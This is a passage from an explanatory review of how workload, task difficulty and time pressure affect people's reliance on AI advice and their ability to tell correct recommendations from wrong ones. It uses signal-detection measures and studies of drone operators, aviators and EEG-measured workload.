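# Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Advice and Explanations

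## What do cognitive load, reliance and discrimination mean, and how are they measured?

Cognitive load, or workload, is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that current demands take up. It has become a concern in artificial intelligence (AI) because organisations commonly use AI systems to recommend decisions, which a person then accepts or rejects. That person provides human oversight, meaning they have both the responsibility and the power to detect and correct the system's errors. The European Union's AI Act explicitly calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*). The people who do this checking are often busy, hurried or facing decisions they find hard. A common worry is that they then accept AI advice more often and also become worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. These are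 separate possible effects, but some popular measures do not separate them.

In a hypothetical insurance company, an AI system recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a reviewer makes the final decision. When she has time, she compares every invoice with the policy and overrules the system if the two don't match. Later that day, she has to handle the same kind of claim between phone calls, and she accepts nearly every recommendation. Her acceptance rate doesn't show whether she has become worse at spotting the system's mistakes, or spots them about as well as before but has become more willing to say yes.

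The reviewer's yes is an example of reliance, which means acting on the AI's advice, whether or not it is correct. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) stress in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that reliance is observable behaviour, while trust is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Verification means checking the advice against the underlying evidence before accepting or rejecting it. It needs its own measure, such as files opened or time spent on them, because a table of decisions doesn't show whether the reviewer accepted the advice after ten minutes of checking or at a glance. Many systems also display an explanation, which is information about why the AI gave its advice, such as highlighted features, similar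 examples or written reasons.

Automation bias is an older term for letting an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert. The insurance reviewer gets a recommendation on every claim, so hers are errors of commission, but a radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots can make both kinds.

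### Busy people, hard cases and short deadlines

The reviewer's afternoon differs from her morning because other tasks compete for her attention. Researchers reproduce that situation with a dual-task experiment, in which people make decisions with AI advice while a second task occupies part of their attention. Decision difficulty is how hard a case is for the person deciding, apart from the demands of other tasks. The reviewer might feel overloaded even on a quiet day with no phone calls if a claim depended on an obscure clause. A deadline differs from both, because with thirty seconds per claim she may be able to give each one her full attention and still not reach the second page of the file.

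These sources of load should be treated separately because they affect the evidence differently. A ringing phone doesn't change the information in the file. A hard claim may contain nothing that would let even a rested expert recognise the wrong answer, so poor discrimination on hard claims might be unrelated to a lack of attention. A deadline can cut verification short without making any step more demanding. If an experimenter gives people both harder cases and less time, they cannot tell which change affected people's behaviour.

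Romeo and Conti summarise earlier reviews of automation bias, which list workload and task complexity as task features that increase reliance, and time pressure as a feature of the setting that does so. The same reviews found automation bias in people doing a single task, and tied it more closely to cognitive load than to multitasking itself. They particularly emphasised that people are more likely to trust automation unduly when it is complicated to verify that it is working correctly. These findings give some reason to expect all three sources to matter, but don't show that they work in the same way or to the same degree.

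### Felt load and measured load

The easiest way to measure load is to ask people about it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that has been standard for nearly 40 years, has people rate a task after finishing it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers often average the ratings, but this hides the source of the load, since a rushed easy task and an unhurried hard one can get the same score. The ratings also depend on what people noticed and still remember.

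Secondary-task measures estimate load from performance rather than self-report. The person does the main task while responding to a simple signal every few seconds, and the experimenter times the responses. If the main task takes up more attention, the person responds more slowly or misses signals. The secondary task has to be light, because a demanding one would itself impose load, as it is meant to do in dual-task experiments. Researchers can also record bodily signals such as eye movements or the brain's electrical activity, which electroencephalography (EEG) measures through electrodes on the scalp. These recordings track load from moment to moment, but the equipment is expensive, hard to calibrate and sensitive to noise.

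*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured the same people's cognitive load with a questionnaire and a secondary task, and the two gave different results. Twenty computer-science students read six Java programs of roughly 30 to 70 lines and could consult Google's Gemini chatbot for only three of them. After each program they took a four-question quiz without AI. Throughout the reading and the quiz, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student responded by pressing a button on the thumb. Students reacted 11.2% more slowly on the programs where they had the chatbot, but there was no significant change in their NASA-TLX ratings (p = 0.180) or their answers to a single question about how easy the task was (p = 0.161).

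Typing prompts could itself have slowed the button presses, so White and colleagues excluded the periods in which students typed. Including them would have raised the estimated slowdown to 13.5%. Reactions were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when nobody had the chatbot or typed anything, so any load the AI added persisted after students stopped using it. Average quiz scores were nearly the same with AI (3.22 out of 4) and without it (3.23), but scores so close to the maximum left little room for a benefit to appear.

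The experiment shows that reaction times and questionnaire ratings can diverge, so finding no difference on the NASA-TLX does not show that participants were equally loaded. White and colleagues go somewhat further than the data when they conclude that the students did not accurately perceive the effort they were spending. The reaction-time result rests on 8,048 button presses, while twenty students rating six tasks give at most 120 questionnaires, which could easily have missed a modest rise in felt load. The students also filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, some minutes after the reading. Slower reactions are not necessarily a bad sign either, since, as White and colleagues acknowledge, extra load sometimes reflects deeper engagement.

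Using the AI was itself a source of load in the experiment, because the students had to understand the code and manage the chatbot at the same time. Load is usually treated as an outside influence on how people use AI. In their written comments, many students said that they took the chatbot's answers at face value when the code was simple and checked them against their own reading when it was complex. About a quarter had let the chatbot's explanations replace reading the code. These are the students' own accounts, and nobody counted how often they accepted a wrong answer, so the study cannot show whether load changed their discrimination. Still, their reports of checking more when the code was complex are a good reason to distinguish decision difficulty from workload.

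### From acceptance rates to discrimination

To tell apart the two explanations of the reviewer's afternoon, we need to know which recommendations were correct and count how often she accepted correct and wrong ones separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice she accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice she accepts. These terms come from signal detection theory, which began with problems such as picking out a faint signal against noise. Berger and colleagues, following earlier work by Langer and colleagues, apply the theory to advice by treating correct advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise.

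The theory works with a simple picture. Each recommendation leaves the reviewer with some impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. She accepts whatever looks sounder than some cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from H and F:

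d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. The same change in share changes z more near the ends of the curve, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises z nearly three times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.55.

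If the reviewer accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice, d′ is zero, no matter how much advice she accepts overall. A higher d′ means she is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice, a positive c means she leans towards rejecting it, and a c of zero means she leans neither way.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is useful. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of correct recommendations and 40% of wrong ones at leisure, and 95% and 75% under load. The upper two rows of the table describe these situations. The lower two are hypothetical, and in each, only one of her two characteristics changes.

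| Invented reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At leisure | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Under load | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.97 | −1.16 |
| Readier to accept, discrimination as at leisure | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.53 | −1.16 |
| Weaker discrimination, readiness as at leisure | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.97 | −0.51 |

Under load, her discrimination falls from 1.53 to 0.97 and her bias towards accepting more than doubles. In the row where only her readiness to accept changes, her acceptance of wrong advice still rises from 40% to 65%, although she discriminates as well as before. A change of bias alone would therefore produce 25 of the 35 extra wrong recommendations she accepts in every hundred under load. An experimenter who reports only F has not shown whether a rise in the acceptance of wrong advice reflects weaker discrimination, a greater bias towards accepting, or both.

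How often the reviewer accepts correct advice helps distinguish weaker discrimination from a greater readiness to accept advice. Weaker discrimination with no change of bias would have lowered her acceptance of correct advice from 90% to 84%, because more of it would have looked doubtful to her. A greater readiness to accept raises her acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. A reviewer who has only become readier to accept advice may need a reason to be stricter, or cognitive forcing (interface steps that make people think before they can accept advice). Strictness helps little if she can no longer tell good advice from bad, since she will reject correct recommendations along with the wrong ones.

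In Berger and colleagues' model, leaning towards acceptance (a negative c) improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person, while a neutral bias works best when the two are about equally accurate. The number of errors the insurance reviewer lets through depends on both F and how often her system errs.

The formulas assume bell curves of equal width, but most experiments on AI advice include too few decisions per person to check this. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z then has no finite value. If an experiment contains only four wrong recommendations, a participant who accepts all of them has no computable d′ unless the researcher adjusts the counts, and the choice of adjustment affects the resulting d′.

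### Which decisions should count?

So far, H and F have covered every recommendation. But the reviewer would have made many of the same decisions without the AI, and in those cases her "acceptance" is little evidence of its influence. This is Schemmer and colleagues' main objection to simple acceptance rates. It matters ethically whether an AI led someone to abandon a correct decision or only repeated a mistake the person was about to make anyway.

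Their remedy is to record what people think before they see the advice. The participant decides, receives the advice, and then decides again. Cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start drop out, and the remaining cases give two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
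- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person stuck to the original answer, among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would never wrongly follow or ignore the AI. For decisions with only two options, when the person and the AI initially disagree, relative AI reliance is the signal-detection hit rate H, and relative self-reliance is 1 − F, where F is the false-alarm rate. Berger and colleagues compute their rates this way, using only disagreements.

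The sign of c can depend on which cases are counted. Suppose the invented reviewer, working at leisure with 100 correct and 100 wrong recommendations, would have reached the AI's answer by herself on 80 of the correct ones, and accepts 10 of the remaining 20. She would have made the AI's mistake by herself on 30 of the wrong ones, and accepts 10 of the remaining 70. Over all the advice, H is 0.90 and F is 0.40 as before, and c is −0.51, which indicates a leaning towards accepting. Over the disagreements alone, H is 0.50, F is 0.14 and c is +0.53, which indicates a leaning towards rejecting. Her d′ also changes, from 1.53 to 1.07. Anyone comparing c across experiments should check which decisions each one counted.

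Real experiments tend to produce data like the second count. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting deepfakes. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a marked reluctance to change one's mind. The datasets were not about workload, but they are evidence against assuming that people ordinarily give in to AI and that load can only make this worse.

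Relative self-reliance, taken alone, can overstate how well people tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants (199 were analysed) to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong on half. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, from which the researchers infer that people could recognise wrong advice well. But relative AI reliance was only 30%. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where they should have and 28% of the cases where they should not have. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.04, which means they barely discriminated and resisted wrong advice only because they resisted advice in general. In a second group, which also saw the words that had influenced the AI's prediction, the two switching rates were 39% and 31%, giving a d′ of about 0.23.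 Both d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages. Participants' own accuracy before any advice was around 55%, close to chance, so they had little knowledge to test the advice against.

Other common measures are narrower. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. All three measure how much people rely on the AI, but they don't distinguish appropriate from inappropriate reliance unless the researcher splits the cases by whether the AI was correct.

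Researchers also use different terms for the same behavior. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three labels for cases where a person starts out wrong and then accepts correct advice: "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the technology dominance view. The last label alone could lead a reader to mistake a success for a failure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, notes that there is still limited research on whether they are valid across domains and whether there is any consensus about them. Here, overreliance always means accepting wrong advice.

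### How much and when

A different approach starts from the losses that mistakes cause. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, observed that the usual definitions can lead to contradictory conclusions. A person working with an AI often does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed the AI more. Yet in such experiments, researchers often find that most errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

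Both can be true if people follow the AI on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person's actual payoff, B, with three others:

- R is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the same human answer and the same AI answer, and always makes the best choice between the two answers.
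- Rᵐ is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but may pick the best occasions for it.
- R₀ is the payoff from the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the human.

Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/Δ, measures how much a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/Δ, measures how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Both are divided by Δ = R − R₀, the most that case-by-case judgment can add.

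Suppose, with invented figures again, that a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right on 70 of them and the person on 30, and the files contain enough evidence to tell who is right. The ideal decision-maker gets all 100 right, and always following the AI gets 70, so Δ is 30. The real person follows the AI 70 times, which is the right number, but the AI is wrong in 14 of those cases and right in 14 of the 30 where the person overrules it. That leaves 72 correct decisions. The reliance loss is zero, so telling this person to trust the AI either more or less would not help. The discrimination loss is 28/30, or 93% of what good judgment could have added.

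Something close to this seems to have happened in an influential 2021 experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the American law-school admission test. They suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this explained very little of the shortfall in their performance. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss. Because no two cases in such data are quite alike, the main analysis assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows which answer turned out to be right, which makes people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

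Discrimination loss and d′ are related but can differ. Every acceptance of wrong advice lowers the reviewer's d′, even if accepting was reasonable given what she could have known. Discrimination loss measures only how far she falls short of Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker, who also makes some reasonable decisions that turn out wrong. The difference matters most when an AI's errors follow no pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that nobody can pick out purely random errors case by case, so the best policy is then to follow the person or the AI, whichever is right more often. A low d′ in that situation reflects the cases themselves, and more free attention would not raise it.

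Measuring relative reliance or reliance loss requires the person's own answer, and asking for it may change the behaviour under study. In another experiment from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation straight away, while others had to commit to a prediction first. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people who committed first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Researchers can avoid the extra step by comparing a group that gets advice with a group that gets none, as Berger and colleagues did for some of their datasets, but they then have to infer how often people changed their minds. A busy reviewer rarely writes down her own answer before looking at the AI's, so experiments that require this may show more careful decisions than people make at work.

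## What happens when people use AI advice while busy with other tasks?

In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) had 30 people act as drone operators, running several tasks at once with AI help on one of them. Their situation was similar to that of the insurance reviewer who handles claims between phone calls. This study is the most direct test of how people use AI advice while busy, because the researchers set the workload themselves and looked at checking as well as reliance.

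### More reliance, fewer checks

Participants ran a simulated drone command-and-control mission made up of several tasks. In one task, an AI system raised alerts, and participants could use automatic rerouting and view explanations. The explanations were the simplest kind, which the researchers call Level 1, and gave only basic perceptual information. The system missed some events and raised many false alerts.

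Each participant worked under six conditions, which combined low, medium or high workload with high or low priority for the AI-supported task. The researchers measured accuracy, use of automatic rerouting, how well participants caught the AI's misses and identified its false alerts, and how much they used the explanations.

As workload rose, people did worse on the AI-supported task and relied on the AI more, especially when that task had low priority. They also verified fewer alerts, even though false ones were common. Their use of the explanations changed significantly only with the priority of the task.

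Every participant went through all six conditions, so differences between careful and careless people can't explain the rise in reliance. Priority matters when applying the result to a workplace, because two equally busy insurance reviewers may treat the AI's recommendations quite differently if one's manager prioritizes reviewing claims and the other's prioritizes answering the phone.

The effect of workload on the use of explanations was not significant, but with 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Busy people may also have little reason to skip basic perceptual information because it is quick to take in, which would not be true of a page of written reasons. An explanation can also show people why the AI raised an alert without their finding out whether the alert is right. The six conditions varied only workload and priority, so the experiment didn't compare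 systems with and without explanations and can't show whether explanations helped.

The operators may not have been wrong to check less. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of alerts are false, that a check always exposes a false one, and that following a false alert wastes 60 seconds on a needless detour. A check then saves an average of 18 seconds of detour time. If a check takes ten seconds, an operator with nothing else to do should check every alert, but not if looking away for those ten seconds sets her other tasks back by the equivalent of 25 seconds. Low priority also gives her less reason to check, because if a needless detour matters half as much, the average saving falls to the equivalent of nine seconds.

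Alami and colleagues describe the extra reliance as proper offloading and worry about the drop in verification. In the 2024 dissertation *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, Alami is more critical, concluding that high workload and low priority impaired the proper use of such systems. Alami also found that training reduced blind reliance. The fall in accuracy doesn't show which view is right, because a heavier workload would probably lower accuracy even for someone who divided her attention perfectly. Her performance should be compared with the best she could have done across all her tasks.

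### What skipped checks do to discrimination

People who verify fewer alerts may still be just as good at discrimination, meaning telling correct alerts from false ones. Calculating d′, a measure of discrimination, requires both the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, and how well people identified false alerts provides information only about F. A participant who identified fewer false alerts may have judged alerts less well, or may have judged them equally well but checked fewer. How well people detected the AI's misses doesn't help measure discrimination either, because when the AI misses something there is no advice to accept or reject.

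Some arithmetic shows how much skipped checks could matter. Imagine an operator who accepts 95% of the true alerts she checks and 10% of the false ones, and who follows every alert she doesn't check. If she checks a share v of all alerts, her overall rates are:

H = 0.95v + (1 − v)

F = 0.10v + (1 − v)

| Invented operator | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked alerts only | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
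| All alerts, 90% checked | 0.955 | 0.19 | 2.57 | −0.41 |
| All alerts, 40% checked | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.70 | −1.21 |

When she goes from checking 90% of alerts to checking 40%, her overall d′ falls by a third and her bias towards acceptance roughly triples, even though she judges the alerts she checks exactly as before. An experimenter with only the overall rates would conclude that load had weakened her discrimination. Her decisions taken together do discriminate less well, but only because she checks fewer alerts.

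To separate the two, an experimenter would have to record which alerts each person checked and calculate d′ for those alone. Even this might not work, because busy people may save their checks for alerts that look suspicious, and those may be easier or harder to judge than the alerts they check when they aren't busy.

Alami and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that a higher workload can lead people to check fewer alerts. If people follow most of the alerts they don't check, they will follow more false ones, which increases overreliance. It is still unclear whether workload also makes people worse at judging the alerts they do check.

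### Older findings on automation

Researchers studied how busy people oversee fallible machines long before AI advice became common. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment in which people did two simulated flight tasks by hand while automation monitored engine gauges. The automation sometimes failed to deal with a malfunction, and participants were supposed to notice and step in. They missed many more of these failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When people had only the gauges to watch, they were good at catching the failures.

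That comparison between one task and several is the classic evidence that competing work makes people stop watching a machine, and Alami and colleagues' verification result is consistent with it. It isn't a general rule, though, because Romeo and Conti report automation bias in people with a single task. The failures in the 1993 experiment also led to errors of omission, whereas a false alert is easier to notice.

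In a 2006 study of simulated drone control under high workload, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens distinguished two ways that operators depend on an alert system. Operators can get on with other work while the system is silent, and they can respond promptly when it sounds. Misses mainly disrupt the other work, because operators who know that the system overlooks things will keep glancing at the raw data. False alerts mainly undermine prompt responses, because operators learn that many alerts don't signal a real problem.

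As their workload rose, participants in Alami and colleagues' experiment relied on the system more and verified its alerts less, even though, by that reasoning, its many false alerts should have made them suspicious. The researchers didn't vary the false-alert rate, so the experiment can't show how much suspicion the false alerts caused, only that higher workload increased reliance.

### Trust and use under load

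Evidence from multitasking studies suggests that trust does not explain why busy people rely on a system. In a 2004 study of how people detect deceptive information, David Biros and colleagues reported that people under a higher task load used automation more, largely regardless of how much they trusted it.

A heavier load can even lower trust. In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) had 40 students do three tasks at once in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that simulates cockpit work. The students steered a drifting target with a joystick, managed fuel, and watched four gauges with the help of a warning light. In each 20-minute block, the light gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false ones (70% correct). The students could easily check a warning, because the pointer on a gauge reached the end of its range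 only when the warning was real. The researchers varied the load by making the target drift more or less often.

They also varied which task had priority. Several earlier studies had only told participants which task mattered most, and had found little effect. Sato and colleagues suspected that people need a measurable goal to shift their attention properly, so they gave each student a steering target based on that student's practice performance. One group had to steer one standard deviation better than their practice average. The other group could steer one standard deviation worse, which left them more attention for the gauges and the fuel.

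The researchers expected harder steering to lower trust in the warning light among students who had to put steering first, because they would concentrate on steering and see too little of what the light did to judge it. Instead, harder steering lowered trust in the light's performance among students who could let their steering get worse, and made no difference to trust among those who had to put steering first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that busy people lose trust in an aid because they stop watching it.

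In Sato and colleagues' experiment, prioritizing steering over the task with automated help removed the effect of load on trust. In Alami and colleagues' experiment, giving the AI-supported task low priority strengthened the effect of workload on reliance. The two results don't conflict, because the first concerns what people reported and the second what they did, but they are a reason not to use trust questionnaires to predict what busy people will do. Sato and colleagues also cite Dixon and Wickens for the point that an alert system's errors can add to workload. An error-prone system may therefore contribute to the workload that leads people to check it less.

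*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, measured both trust in automation and use of it in the same 17 army aviators, who had an average of about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators completed four trials of roughly five minutes on the Army's version of the same task battery, doing four tasks at once with automation available for each. They could switch the automation on at any time, including in response to an on-screen prompt that appeared when their performance on a task fell below a threshold.

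The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust technology before the trials and another about their trust in this automation after each one. People who scored higher on the first tended to score higher on the second (p = 0.047), but neither score predicted how much they used the automation (all p > 0.48). With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, the result counts against using trust ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour, as we would expect from Schemmer and colleagues' distinction between the two.

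The type of task mattered far more. Aviators switched the automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for fuel management and 51 of 68 for steering, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. Ranes and colleagues note that fuel management and steering need continuous attention or constant adjustment, which may be why people chose to automate them so often.

The aviators rated their workload on a sliding scale several times during each trial, and the average rating was higher where they followed a prompt (20.8) than where they did not (15.9). The p-value for this relationship was below 0.001 in a first analysis and 0.036 in a second, which was better suited to data with little variation. Ranes and colleagues write that higher workload increased the following of prompts, but their data don't establish that it was the cause. The ratings were self-reported, and a prompt appeared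 only when performance was already slipping. An aviator who was struggling with a task might well have reported a higher workload and accepted help because of the struggle, even if workload did not change how she weighed the prompt.

The researchers also manipulated task load, which made no significant difference to how much people used the automation. But they varied only the order of easier and harder periods. One sequence ran 3-9-6-9-3 on their difficulty scale and the other 9-3-9-6-9. If the periods were equally long, the two sequences averaged 6.0 and 7.2, so the study did not compare a quiet trial with a busy one. The result therefore has little bearing on Alami and colleagues' finding.

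The automation was set to be 90% reliable in two of the four trials and 70% reliable in the other two, and the aviators used it about equally at both levels. This is the result that bears most on discrimination, although telling a better system from a worse one is a coarser kind of discrimination than d′ measures. The aviators also had little chance to learn the difference. Each trial was short, and the researchers lowered reliability by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, so the worse version may have seemed only a little sluggish, which is harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

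Greater use of the automation was associated with higher scores, by about one point for every additional 10% of the time it was on, but not with lower workload ratings (p = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation after switching it on. That would be the opposite of what Alami and colleagues' participants did when busy. The Army researchers recorded eye movements, which could test this idea, but did not include them in this analysis.

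### Simulated load and a countdown

Two 2026 student theses, one on judging AI-generated text and one on taking ChatGPT's advice, add less evidence about the effects of load than their titles suggest.

In *Too Distracted to Think Straight?*, Glinkowski (2026) studied whether distraction makes young adults worse at telling true AI-generated statements from false ones. He did not get ethics approval to test people, so he had a language model, GPT-5.5, play 159 invented young adults. Each persona judged ten statements, half of them true. One group had no other task, a second group first removed tags from a sentence, and a third also wrote a sentence backwards and spelled out a series of numbers. Accuracy was 87% with no extra task, 84% with one and 80% with several. Only the group with several tasks differed significantly from the others.

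Glinkowski says that this is not direct evidence about real young adults, and the detailed results support his caution. All 53 personas in the high-load group rated the load they had felt as 6, which would not happen with a group of real people. In trial runs with a smaller model, the personas scored 100% every time, whatever the load, so the size of the effect depends on which model simulates the participants. The extra tasks also came before the statements rather than alongside them. At most, the thesis is evidence of how one language model handles a longer prompt.

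Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, analysed data from 71 people, mostly psychology students under 20. In each round, participants saw how another player had behaved, received advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or a fellow participant, and chose whether to risk money on that player. They made 16 decisions with advice at their own pace, then 16 with a timer on the screen. They followed the advice about 41–42% of the time in every condition, with no significant effect of the timer (p = 0.999) or the supposed adviser (p = 0.551).

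The design is too weak to make this a useful counterexample to the claim that load raises acceptance. The timed rounds always came second, after the students had practised and perhaps grown tired or bored, and any of these could have hidden an effect of the timer or produced a false one. The timer also imposed time pressure without adding a second task, and the questionnaires at the end did not measure how loaded the students had felt. Voorter calculated that the study needed at least 104 participants. The estimated odds ratio for load was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.24, which is consistent with a shift of five or six percentage points in either direction. The analysis counted how often students followed the advice without separating good advice from bad, so it could not show whether load affected their ability to tell the two apart.

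## Do harder decisions weaken people's checks on AI advice?

A student in Sato and colleagues' cockpit simulation could check a doubtful warning by glancing at a gauge. The insurance reviewer has no such check when a claim depends on an obscure clause. The hard claim takes up her attention, much as phone calls do, but it also leaves her without an answer of her own to compare with the AI's. If she doesn't know what the clause means, having more attention to spare won't help her form one.

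Someone who sees only the operator's decisions can't tell these effects apart. The hypothetical drone operator who checked only 40% of alerts had a d′ of 1.70. An operator who checks every alert, but can work out the truth for only 40% of them and follows the AI on the rest, would have the same d′. Fewer competing tasks would help the first operator but not the second, who lacks the knowledge to benefit from more checking.

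### Measuring workload on hard images

Few studies of difficulty also measure workload. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) did so in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, using EEG to record brain activity while 34 people identified objects in noisy images.

In each trial, participants saw an image and had six seconds to choose one of four possible answers. They then answered a short question about confidence, saw the same image with the AI's answer marked, and had another six seconds to make a final choice. In half of the trials, a heatmap over the image also showed which areas had most influenced the AI. Each person saw 240 images, 80 easy, 80 medium and 80 hard. The researchers set these levels based on the amount of noise and on how quickly, confidently and accurately earlier participants had identified each image. The AI was equally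 accurate at every level, answering correctly on 64 of the 80 images.

The researchers analysed reliance using each person's measured workload rather than the preset difficulty levels, because an image that is hard for one person may be easy for another. They calculated a workload index from the EEG recorded during the first choice, before any advice appeared. The index divides the strength of theta waves (4–7 cycles per second) at the front of the head by the strength of alpha waves (8–12 cycles per second) further back. As a task becomes more demanding, theta waves grow stronger and alpha waves grow weaker, so a higher index indicates a higher workload. An algorithm then sorted each person's readings into high and low workload groups.

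The odds that participants would resist wrong advice were about a tenth as high under high workload as under low workload (odds ratio 0.101, 95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.210). Their willingness to switch to correct advice did not change significantly (odds ratio 0.787, interval 0.547 to 1.103), so a general shift toward accepting advice can't by itself explain the result.

The regression coefficients that Zhang and colleagues published can be roughly converted into signal-detection measures, assuming that the researchers coded low and high workload symmetrically around zero. The figures below are for a typical participant and cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

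| Measured workload | Switched to correct advice (H) | Switched to wrong advice (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.57 | 0.03 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| High | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.7 | +0.3 |

On these figures, discrimination fell by about two-thirds, and people also became less reluctant to change their minds.

Part of the fall comes from how the researchers counted overreliance. With four options, a person and an AI can choose different wrong answers. The researchers counted this as overreliance if the person then switched to the AI's answer, but left the case out if the person kept their own. The score therefore gets worse when people start out wrong more often, even if they are no more willing to switch.

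This distortion has a limit. Among cases in which the AI is wrong and the person disagrees with it, let p be the share in which the person starts out right, and s the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer, whether or not the first answer was right. The odds of resisting wrong advice, as the researchers counted them, are then p(1 − s)/s. A person who guesses blindly among the three options that the AI did not choose is right a third of the time. So even if people guessed on every high-workload image and always started out right on low-workload ones, the counting rule alone would cut the odds only to a third of their low-workload value. The actual odds fell to a tenth, and the upper end of the confidence interval is about a fifth. People must therefore have switched to wrong advice more often under high workload. Correcting for the largest possible distortion would put d′ under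 high workload at about 1.3, still well below 2.0.

Overreliance was only part of the problem on high-workload images. On low-workload images, people and the AI were each right about 80% of the time when working alone, with people slightly ahead, and people with AI advice were right about 92% of the time. On high-workload images, the AI alone was still right about 80% of the time, but people with advice were right only about 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. They accepted more wrong advice, but they also rejected about half of the correct advice they had initially disagreed with. This doesn't fit the common worry that people simply defer to the machine on hard cases. Zhang and colleagues also reject that reading, and describe the participants as more willing to switch but "much more erratic in judging when to do so".

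The heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy at either level of workload. The experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between workload levels in how the heatmaps affected people's resistance to wrong advice, because its estimate of that difference was imprecise (odds ratio 0.49, interval 0.16 to 1.37). Zhang and colleagues point out that a heatmap often highlights a sensible part of the image even when the AI has named the wrong object, which makes it a poor tool for catching errors.

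### Workload, difficulty and the six-second limit

The researchers varied the difficulty of the images and measured the workload that followed. They did not give participants a second task or change their workload in any other way. When the medium images were left out, the EEG workload groups matched the preset easy and hard levels 79% of the time, so "high workload" largely meant "hard image".

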